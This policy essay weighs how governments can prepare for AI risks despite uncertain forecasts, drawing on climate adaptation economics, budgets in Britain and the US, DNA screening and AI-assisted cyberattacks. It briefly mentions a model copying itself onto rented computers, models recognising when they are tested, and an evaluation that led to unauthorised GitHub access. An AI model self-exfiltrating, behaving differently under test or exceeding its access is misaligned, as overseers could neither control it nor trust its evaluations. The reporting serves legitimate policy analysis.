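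The Dutch Delta Programme also reviews its strategies on a fixed cycle and keeps later choices open. It has firmer backing, because a law gives it a dedicated fund and a commissioner who reports to parliament every year. Its best-known flexible measure is pumping sand onto the coast each year, which the Dutch can increase if the sea rises faster or reduce if it rises more slowly. London can't adjust a barrier this way, which is one reason its decision is harder.

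### Why wider uncertainty can strengthen the case for acting

The Thames planners found steps that suited the whole range of forecasts. A further argument says that a wider range can itself be a reason to do more. Suppose the damage from warming is the square of the temperature rise in degrees. A certain rise of 3 degrees then does 9 units of damage. If the rise is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average rise is still 3, but the average damage is

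0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 4.5² = 0.5 × 2.25 + 0.5 × 20.25 = 11.25.

The bad case adds more damage than the good case removes, so uncertainty raises the average damage. This is true of any curve that steepens like this one, which mathematicians call convex, and the result is known as Jensen's inequality. Uncertainty would not change the average if the line were straight, and would lower it if the curve flattened out.

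Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues made this argument in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014), in reply to people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to cut emissions. They showed that if damage is convex, more uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide always means more expected damage, and that disagreement among experts has the same effect. They also applied the argument to sea walls. Suppose every 10 centimetres of sea-level rise doubles how often water comes over a wall. If the sea is sure to rise 50 centimetres, floods become 32 times as frequent. If it is equally likely to rise 30 or 70 centimetres, they become 68 times as frequent on average, since (8 + 128) ÷ 2 = 68. Because of this uncertainty alone, the builders have to add about 11 centimetres to the wall to bring the average back to 32.

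Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that any appeal to uncertainty is a reason for more concern about warming. That goes a little too far, because expected damage can rise without making any particular measure more worthwhile. The table uses the squared-damage example again.

| | Certain rise of 3 degrees | Even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if nobody acts | 9 | 11.25 |
| Damage avoided by taking 1 degree off the rise | 5 | 5 |
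| Damage avoided by cutting the rise by a third | 5 | 6.25 |

A measure that removes a fixed 1 degree of warming is worth no more under uncertainty, even though the expected total damage is higher. One that cuts warming by a third is worth 25% more, because it removes more degrees when warming is greater. Emissions cuts work more like the second measure, since each tonne of carbon dioxide does more harm if the climate is sensitive. If damage rose as the cube of temperature, even removing a fixed degree would be worth more under uncertainty. The argument for acting therefore depends on how steep the damage curve is and how the measure works.

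### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument to its extreme in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He was concerned with the tail of the distribution, the part that covers very large losses. Suppose a loss of 1 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 has 1/4, a loss of 4 has 1/8, and so on without end. Every possible loss adds 1/2 to the average, so the average of this fat-tailed distribution is infinite. If the probability instead starts at 3/4 and falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the loss doubles, the average is only 1.5.

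Weitzman argued that scientists have too few observations to rule out a fat tail for warming. Data about ordinary warming provide little evidence about a rise of 10 or 20 degrees, so the probability of such a rise shrinks slowly as the temperature increases. Weitzman also made the standard assumption that each further loss hurts people more as they approach destitution. Together, these make the expected harm unlimited, so society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman didn't recommend this, but concluded that the results of cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on what the analyst assumes about disasters nobody has observed.

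William Nordhaus, who built the best-known model of climate and the economy, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the potential harm is unlimited. People don't behave as if harm were unlimited. They don't spend their whole income to avoid a tiny risk of death, and societies don't spend all of theirs on asteroid defence. Nordhaus also stressed that governments can change course as they learn. In his analysis, a climate catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, very steep damage, and a failure to cut emissions as the evidence came in.

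Limiting the worst possible loss to about a million lowers the fat-tailed average from infinity to 11. With a limit of about a billion, the average is 16. But if harm grows faster than the loss, as Weitzman assumed, the average depends far more on the limit chosen. Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman's warning still applies to anyone who calculates an average from ordinary cases and leaves out the extremes.

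Weitzman knew that the same reasoning could apply to other dangers, and he named runaway computer systems as one. If every such danger justified unlimited spending, a planner would have no way to divide a budget among them.

### Cutting emissions when the models disagree

Weitzman and Nordhaus both worked with probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) does not assign probabilities to the deepest disagreements. The researchers built 100 models by combining different published assumptions about population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. They worked out the best emissions policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models. They picked the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short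 of the best one for a given model.

That policy ends net emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Treating all 100 models as equally likely and maximising the average outcome delays the end of net emissions by nearly thirty years. Peak warming under the chosen policy ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 degrees depending on the model, but it reaches 5 degrees across all combinations of policy and model.

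Emitting too much leads to far greater regret than emitting too little. When a policy emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much, the average regret was about four times as high, and the largest regret about fifteen times as high, as when it emitted 500 billion tonnes too little. This conclusion doesn't depend only on the worst case, because choosing the policy with the lowest average regret gives nearly the same path until 2050.

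The result depends on which models the researchers included. The highest regrets come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists dispute whether it does. Rennels and colleagues also had few usable published estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, so they could explore many ways for warming to be worse than expected but few ways for emissions cuts to be ruinously expensive. This may exaggerate the imbalance. Their policies are also fixed from the start, so the study can't show how much a government would gain by adjusting its policy as it learns, as the Thames planners do.

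### What protection is worth, and who pays for it

In *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (2025), the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, examined 320 adaptation investments in 12 countries and estimated that each dollar invested would bring more than $10 in benefits over ten years. The benefits include avoided losses, economic gains such as better harvests from irrigation, and social and environmental gains such as better health. More than half of the benefits would come even if no disaster struck, so many of the projects belong in Hallegatte's no-regret class.

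These figures are mostly forecasts from project appraisals, which people usually write when they want a project approved. Weak proposals are less likely to reach an appraisal, so the average for appraised projects is a poor guide to what the next dollar would earn. Ratios also depend on how much weight the analyst gives to later years. For example, a wall that costs £10 million and prevents £1 million of damage a year for 50 years returns £3.10 for every pound if the analyst discounts future benefits by 2% a year, but £1.40 at 7%. Still, a project with an estimated ratio of 10 would pay for itself even if the appraisal had overstated the benefits fivefold.

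Spending is far below what such ratios would suggest. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* put developing countries' needs at $310–365 billion a year by 2035. The lower figure comes from models and the higher one from what countries say they require. International public finance for adaptation was $26 billion in 2023, less than in the previous year, so the projected needs are 12 to 14 times as large. This comparison overstates the shortfall because it leaves out private investment and what those countries spend themselves, but no plausible amount of private money would close a gap of that size.

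Cheap measures go undone partly because the people who would pay for them would get little of the benefit. Private owners maintain many of the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier. If raising a wall costs its owner £1 million and prevents £5 million of expected damage, but only £200,000 of that damage would be on the owner's land, the owner can expect to lose £800,000 on work that is well worth doing for London. Rosanes reports that some agency officials doubt the upstream work is feasible because so many landowners have to take part. Hallegatte also blames a shortage of money and technology in poor countries, a lack of information, and legal obstacles. None of these problems is a disagreement about the forecast, so a better forecast wouldn't remove them.

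Some protective measures have made people more vulnerable. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers in what is now Bangladesh built embankments around low-lying islands to keep out the tide. The embankments also kept out the silt that used to build up the land. *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges–Brahmaputra tidal delta plain* (Auerbach et al., 2015) reports that land inside the embankments had fallen 1 to 1.5 metres below neighbouring natural land. When Cyclone Aila broke some of the embankments in 2009, the tide flooded large areas for up to two years.

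Protection can also attract people into danger. If a wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5%, but the property behind it grows from £100 million to £500 million, the expected loss rises from £2 million to £2.5 million a year. The Thames plan's area had about 500,000 homes when the agency drew up the plan and 586,000 by its ten-year review, so a failure would now hurt more people. This doesn't show that the defences were a mistake, because London would have grown anyway and people gain from living there. The agency has begun to respond by opposing ground-floor homes near the barrier.

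### Where AI is different

The Thames planners' starting point applies well to AI, though much of the rest of their approach is harder to transfer. A hospital, for example, can find out how long it could treat patients without its computers before anyone agrees on how quickly AI-assisted hacking will grow.

Above all, AI has no agreed damage function, meaning a formula that turns the size of a change into the harm it does. Climate economists also disagree about theirs, so Rennels and colleagues had to use five, but all five start from temperature, which anyone can measure. AI has no agreed equivalent of temperature, and a higher score on a mathematics test doesn't translate into a number of lost jobs or successful attacks. Without a damage function, nobody can say whether the harm is convex. It might be for unemployment, if a country can cope with 1% of workers losing their jobs in a year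 but not with 20%. For the worst outcomes the curve has to flatten, because no further harm is possible after extinction.

Much of the disagreement about AI is also about timing, and uncertainty about timing has a different effect. Suppose a measure takes five years to put in place. If the harm will certainly come in year 10, a government can wait five years and still be ready. If the harm is equally likely to come in year 6 or year 14, the government has to start within a year to be sure of being ready. If it is equally likely to come in year 3 or year 17, the measure has a 50% chance of being too late even if the government starts immediately, so the wider range halves the measure's value.

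AI also has few slow physical indicators. The Thames planners have sea level records from Southend going back to 1950, which show a rise of a few millimetres a year. Tests of AI often go out of date within two years, and METR's November report moved several forecasts within weeks, so a review every five years would be too infrequent to be useful. Hackers also look for weaknesses in a defence, which the sea doesn't do.

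## Is too little being done on AI, and do the two arguments explain it?

Britain and the United States both did more to prepare for AI in the autumn of 2026. Britain mostly committed public money, while the United States mostly asked companies for promises.

### What the two governments had done by December 2026

On October 24 the British government announced a package worth about £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The table shows its main protective measures, as described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

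| Measure | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing new models |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in the computers that run essential services |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against hackers |
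| Research on jobs | £10 million a year | Working out how AI will change employment |

A year earlier the science department, DSIT (2025), had planned to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, slightly less than the £66 million it received in 2025–26. The extra £120 million would raise that planned budget by half if it covers the same four years, but the Treasury did not specify the period.

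Britain's other plans are less advanced. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to expand two pilot projects in which AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computers. They will also consider a system for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and officials are working out how to respond if AI agents cause an emergency. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" (quoted in Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026).

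The American government relies on a voluntary accord it reached with AI companies on September 29. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies in this way instead of regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until December, when six companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company should have a team monitoring the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have a committee of its board review compliance.

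The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any audit was complete.

The US government spends little on testing AI. NIST, the US standards agency, planned to raise the budget of CAISI, its AI testing centre, from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. For the same year, the administration proposed a $707 million cut at CISA, the agency that helps protect the country's computer systems, MeriTalk reported. That is more than 40 times the planned increase at CAISI. CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

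### Who would respond to an AI emergency?

Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers. Somebody would have to notice, decide which agency was in charge, and have the legal power to shut the computers down. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, used 28 imagined emergencies like this one to work out what governments would need to be able to do. They listed 65 capabilities and had rated 13 by publication. They judged that a government could not usually improvise 12 of the 13 and would have to prepare them in advance. In some emergencies where people lose control of AI, a government would need 12 of the 13 at once.

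The researchers made these ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and they don't put much weight on the numbers. Their point about responsibility is easier to check. They found no British body in charge of working out what all departments together would need in an AI emergency. New reporting laws make this gap more important, because reports will do little good unless somebody in government can trace the cause of an incident and contain the damage. The European Union has required companies to report serious AI incidents since August 2026, and California's law took effect in January.

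Mengesha and colleagues also say that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. This appears out of date. They cite works from 2018 and 2021, but the government's 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, covered the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for deliberate attacks. A better explanation for the gap is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that makes other problems worse over time, rather than a possible emergency.

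Any cut-off of this kind works badly with wide forecasts. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he also gives it a 10% chance of arriving in the next three years. An official who treats it as a risk for 2038 would overlook a yearly chance of about 3%. That is thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000, the level below which the assessment ignores a risk, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

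### Jones's model of how much to spend

None of this shows how much preparation would be enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate it. In the model, people give up some income each year to lower the risk that AI kills everyone, and in return they have a better chance of living out their lives. The main calculation gives no weight to future generations. It uses these inputs:

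- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes in ten years.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's national income (GDP) would remove half of the avoidable part.
- An American life is worth $10 million, the sort of figure US agencies use when they set safety rules. That is about 180 years of average consumption.

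If people spend a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*).

A risk of 0.5% is unavoidable, and each additional year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the rest. People should keep spending until the next dollar of safety is worth less to them than a dollar of consumption. Jones finds that they reach this point at 15.8% of GDP a year, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

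| Change to the inputs | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable part | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that in January 2026 Jones was still arguing for spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

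Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that people will make sacrifices on this scale. Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Scaled up in proportion to a 1% risk, the sacrifice would be about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. That annual figure is much closer to Jones's 1% than to 15.8%.

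The 15.8% doesn't fit Jones's own inputs either. Jones calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years. Yet in the model, people spend 15.8% a year to remove only two thirds of that risk. The formula seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

If both cover ten years, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and with Jones's main inputs the best share is zero. If the starting risk is instead 5%, the lower of two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the same calculation gives a best share of about 8%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure and a guess about how well the money would work.

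### Is current spending too low?

A simpler calculation doesn't need the formula. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion, and would break even if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, or about a tenth of a 1% risk. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and so much money would be hard to spend well.

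CAISI's planned $28 million a year is far easier to justify. Over ten years it would cost $280 million, and it would break even if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 12 million, before counting any smaller disasters it might prevent. The first few teams of model testers probably also do more good per dollar than the hundredth. So there is a strong case for spending several times what governments spend now, and a much weaker one for spending 1% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general, without any special concern for the distant future.

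The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly but questions whether $10 million per life is the right benchmark for extinction. Governments have shown what they will pay to prevent that kind of disaster by defending against asteroids. Chevalier estimates, roughly, that the United States spent $3 billion to reduce the chance of an asteroid killing its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This works out at

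$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.74 million per life,

about a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. With lives valued that low, spending 1% of GDP a year on AI would not pay even if it removed the whole of a 1% risk.

But the asteroid budget may also be too small. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. Given that support, the budget could be low because governments neglect rare disasters, not because people think their lives are worth less in an extinction.

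### Do officials use the two arguments?

If the two arguments explained the low spending, officials who turn down preparation would presumably use them. Some influential people do make similar arguments. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the argument from precedent in a 2023 essay, comparing fear of AI to earlier panics about electric light, cars and the internet. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, came closer to the argument from lack of precedent in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill on the largest AI models and called AI "a technology still in its infancy".

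Newsom also wrote in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed the lighter law that now requires incident reports, although forecasts of AI were hardly more certain by then. He seems to have objected to the particular bill he vetoed. He and Andreessen were both arguing about regulation, and neither explained why a government shouldn't train inspectors or secure its hospitals' computers.

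President Trump has given different reasons. Ahmed reports that he has called talk of AI risks a hoax and said that controlling the pace of American labs would help China. Trump also said the country would be in a very bad position "if we don't win AI", a confident forecast about AI's importance that doesn't fit well with the claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do. The administration's budget office defended the proposed cut at CISA as "eliminating weaponization and waste", a reason unrelated to forecasting AI.

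A minister can doubt the worst forecasts about AI and still see reasons to prepare. In Britain, Narayan thinks it takes some "quite significant and severe" logical leaps to get from today's risks to human extinction, but his government is still paying for defences against hacking and biological threats.

### Other explanations for the neglect

Voters may give politicians little reason to prepare. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

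That study is about natural disasters in one country, so it can't show how people vote on AI. The incentive could be even weaker for AI, because experts disagree. Chevalier asks how the public could judge whether politicians are spending enough when the probability of disaster is so subjective.

The study also shows that governments put off preparing even where neither argument applies. Floods and storms are not unprecedented, and long experience shows that they do great damage to places that haven't prepared, but governments neglect them anyway. London's river walls and Britain's pandemic plan are similar cases. Removing the two arguments might therefore not change much.

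Protection against a global disaster is also a public good, so people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay. Countries therefore face the same problem as the owners of London's river walls. If a measure would cost Britain £1 billion and prevent £40 billion of expected harm worldwide, Britain's share of the benefit might be under £400 million, since it has less than 1% of the world's population. Britain would do better to let another country pay, and every other country can reason the same way. AI companies are in a similar position, and Jones describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma because each company thinks it is better off racing whatever the others do.

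Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha describes experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a climate disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. So uncertainty can stop people from preparing even if none of them thinks it is a good reason not to.

Industry lobbying probably explains some of the weakness of AI regulation. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Lobbying is a poorer explanation for the lack of public preparation, because taxpayers, not companies, would pay for most of that preparation. OpenAI and Anthropic are even contributing to it by offering Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models.

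Kapoor and Narayanan put most of the blame on weak government in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Making schools, hospitals and power grids harder to attack requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to work together. In the United States, decades of extra procedures have given more and more people the chance to block or delay such work. A president can pressure a few AI companies without any of that. The accord of September 2026, four months after the essay, fits this account.

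Their best evidence is that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on policies that they and their critics both support, such as outside audits, so disagreement about AI's future can't have been the only obstacle. But weak government doesn't explain everything, since the administration chose to propose the cut at CISA.

### Causes or excuses

Comparing Britain with the United States gives a rough test of how much the two arguments explain. Before the October package, the AI Security Institute's planned budget was a little over a dollar a year for each person in Britain, while CAISI's $11 million was about three cents for each American. Officials in both countries can read the same forecasts and make the same arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain such a large difference. The test is rough because other American agencies also work on AI security, and one of the arguments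 may be more popular in Washington.

The two arguments therefore seem to be more an excuse for government inaction than a cause of it. Some people sincerely believe the arguments, which may also make delay easier to defend. But governments also neglect dangers that neither argument applies to, and the American officials quoted here gave other reasons for what they did.

Watching what people do when the facts change would provide stronger evidence. An official who is waiting only because nobody can forecast AI should start to act as forecasts narrow, as those for automated AI research did in November. If the official finds a new reason to wait, the old one was probably an excuse. Budget papers written before a decision would also be better evidence than speeches made afterwards. Researchers could also run an experiment in which officials divide an imaginary budget, with half of them first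 reading a rebuttal of one of the arguments. If both groups set aside the same amount for AI, that argument was probably not what was stopping them from preparing.

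## Which AI preparations hold up across the forecasts

A government preparing for AI has to decide what to pay for without waiting for forecasters to agree. It can ask how each measure would turn out if AI advanced more slowly or faster than expected. It also needs to know how long the measure takes to put in place and what harm it could do in the wrong hands. The table gives rough judgements for six measures.

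| Measure | Cost if AI advances slowly | Benefit if AI advances fast | Lead time | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and disclosure | Small; few companies have to report | Large only if officials can act on the reports | Months to a year or two | Leaks of trade secrets or unfixed flaws |
| Government technical staff and testing | Tens of millions a year | Large; most other measures depend on it | Years | False reassurance; accidents during tests |
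| Cyber defence of weak public systems | Low, since ordinary hackers attack them too | Large at first, uncertain against the best models | Days for simple fixes, years for old systems | Attackers can use the same testing tools |
| DNA synthesis screening | Moderate; more checks for laboratories | Large against one route to a pathogen | About a year for rules, several for wide coverage | Unfair exclusion of small firms or honest buyers |
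| Crisis plans and exercises | Very small | Large if somebody fixes the faults they reveal | Months | Depends on the powers in the plan |
| Labour data and expandable income support | Small until people claim | Large for workers, none against catastrophe | A year or more | Intrusive data collection; fraud |

Most of these measures would waste little if AI advances slowly, partly because they also help with problems unrelated to AI. They differ more in lead time, and those with the longest lead times have to start first.

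Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that governments that care mainly about beating their rivals also have a reason to want such measures. A country's gain from AI is the benefit minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption, added up over many years. Suppose one country gets a benefit of 100 a year and loses 30 of it to such damage. Another starts two years later but loses only 10 a year. By the end of year nine, both have gained 630 (9 × 70 = 7 × 90), and the late starter is ahead after that. The numbers are invented, and the leader could learn to cut its losses too. The argument doesn't depend on expecting a catastrophe.

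### Reports and the people who read them

Companies can disclose problems with their AI to the public or to a government agency. Public disclosure lets academics and campaigners check what a company claims, but it can force companies to reveal trade secrets. Winter and Bullock point out that an agency can receive more sensitive details if it can keep them secure. Using both channels adds little burden, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

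The details of a whistleblower law matter more than its cost. California's law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Other employees there are protected if they report lawbreaking, which doesn't help if the danger is legal. Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect people who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

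A reporting law also has to define which models it covers, and that definition can rely on a forecast without anyone noticing. The Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, because amending a statute takes many months. The drawback is that unelected officials would then decide who has to comply.

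Building a technical staff takes longer than adopting a reporting rule, and reports are of little use without that staff. Even a trained team needs time to build each test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for AI models to attack, and two models broke into it the first time the institute used it. A government that waited to hire until it needed such a test would get the result too late.

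Government testing can also cause harm. In August the institute disclosed that its evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI had led to unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy, in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that the institute had drawn good lessons from the mistake. False reassurance may be a greater danger, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

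Closer access would help with that. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the US government place inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear plants, and interview employees regularly. METR's three months inside Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a lot this way. An inspector who sees daily work is harder to fool than a tester who has brief access to a model. But inspectors may grow too friendly with the company, so the government would need to rotate them.

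### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September partly tests whether preparation can work without a forecast. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that many of the attackers used software security experts had built to test their own side's defences. These tools search more thoroughly than a person and learn from their failures immediately. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

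This is good evidence for the general approach. A hospital that had secured its computers against ordinary criminals in 2023 would have stopped most of these attacks, whatever its managers believed about AI. It would still have been safer from those criminals if AI progress had stalled.

However, the NCSC could judge only the attacks it had seen, and its sample could be missing a quiet attack that used a new method. Today's tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

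"Preventable" also refers to steps that organisations could have taken but many hadn't. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated "for far too long". The NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". Whitehouse's November newsletter, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), adds that organisations without strong discipline risk being overwhelmed, even though the flaws are simple and well understood.

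Speed can also make good practice inadequate. Suppose a hospital installs each security fix ten days after the software maker publishes it. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts that to two days, the same schedule leaves the hospital exposed for eight days. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours.

A week after the NCSC's comments, the AI Security Institute published a more worrying result, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The institute had built a simulated network with many recommended protections and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

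The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than the institute intended. The network was small and had no real users. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But a model with better tools or a human partner might do more, so the result doesn't show the limit of what AI can do.

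Good practice therefore worked well against the attacks of autumn 2026 but may work less well against those of 2027. The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to match these abilities during 2027, since they trail the best models by four to six months. The lag was six to ten months in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so defenders now have less time to prepare, even if the best models stop improving.

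Weak public bodies should start with whatever they can finish within that window. They can take unneeded systems off the internet in days or weeks, but replacing an old hospital records system can take years, so that work has to begin well before anyone is sure it is necessary. Tested backups and practice at treating patients without computers help even when an attacker gets in, so they are the better choice for anyone who doubts that prevention will keep working.

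### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence, and some laboratories make their own with desktop machines. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from something dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute supports better screening because an attacker who gets information from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Screening also works whether or not the attacker used AI, so its value doesn't depend on a forecast of AI's abilities.

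On November 5 the US government turned voluntary screening into a requirement for part of the market. According to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a report in *Science*, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and the desktop machines that make it from approved suppliers, who must screen customers and orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should begin in October 2027.

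The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, suppliers abroad that have no US customers, or the many machines already in laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a determined attacker could still get around the minimum length for screening. The standards agency NIST has to do much of the work quickly, with no guarantee of enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to other buyers, and that such a law has already been drafted.

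Getting most suppliers to screen well will take longer than making the rules. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, meeting both targets could still leave up to 28% of all suppliers unable to catch a dangerous order (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). That explains another of the paper's targets, that an attacker shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers are careless.

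Companies mostly support compulsory screening, which makes a law requiring it easier to pass. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that the industry could capture its regulator. For example, a large supplier might favour paperwork that small competitors can't afford. Hopkins also expects American rules to spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

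Screening is still worth having despite these gaps, but only as one of several defences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole new sequence, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Planning around capabilities

Crisis plans usually start from particular emergencies, so the choice of emergencies can distort the plan. American officials once based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists could therefore look useful in 80% of emergencies.

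Capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues adapted to AI in August 2026, tries to make that choice more even and more open. It works like this:

1. Choose the kinds of crisis to cover. They chose people losing control of AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks.
2. For each kind, pick three questions with two possible answers, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Find a severe scenario for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of answers.
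3. List what a government might need to do. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off computing power.
4. Rate each capability in each scenario. Does the crisis call for it? Could a government improvise it? Would the response fail without it? How much would it help, and what side effects would it have?
5. Choose a rule for turning the ratings into priorities.

A cautious government might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while another might count only those that would change the outcome of a crisis. In the pilot, mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the rules for ranking capabilities. If a larger study found the same, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it will accept.

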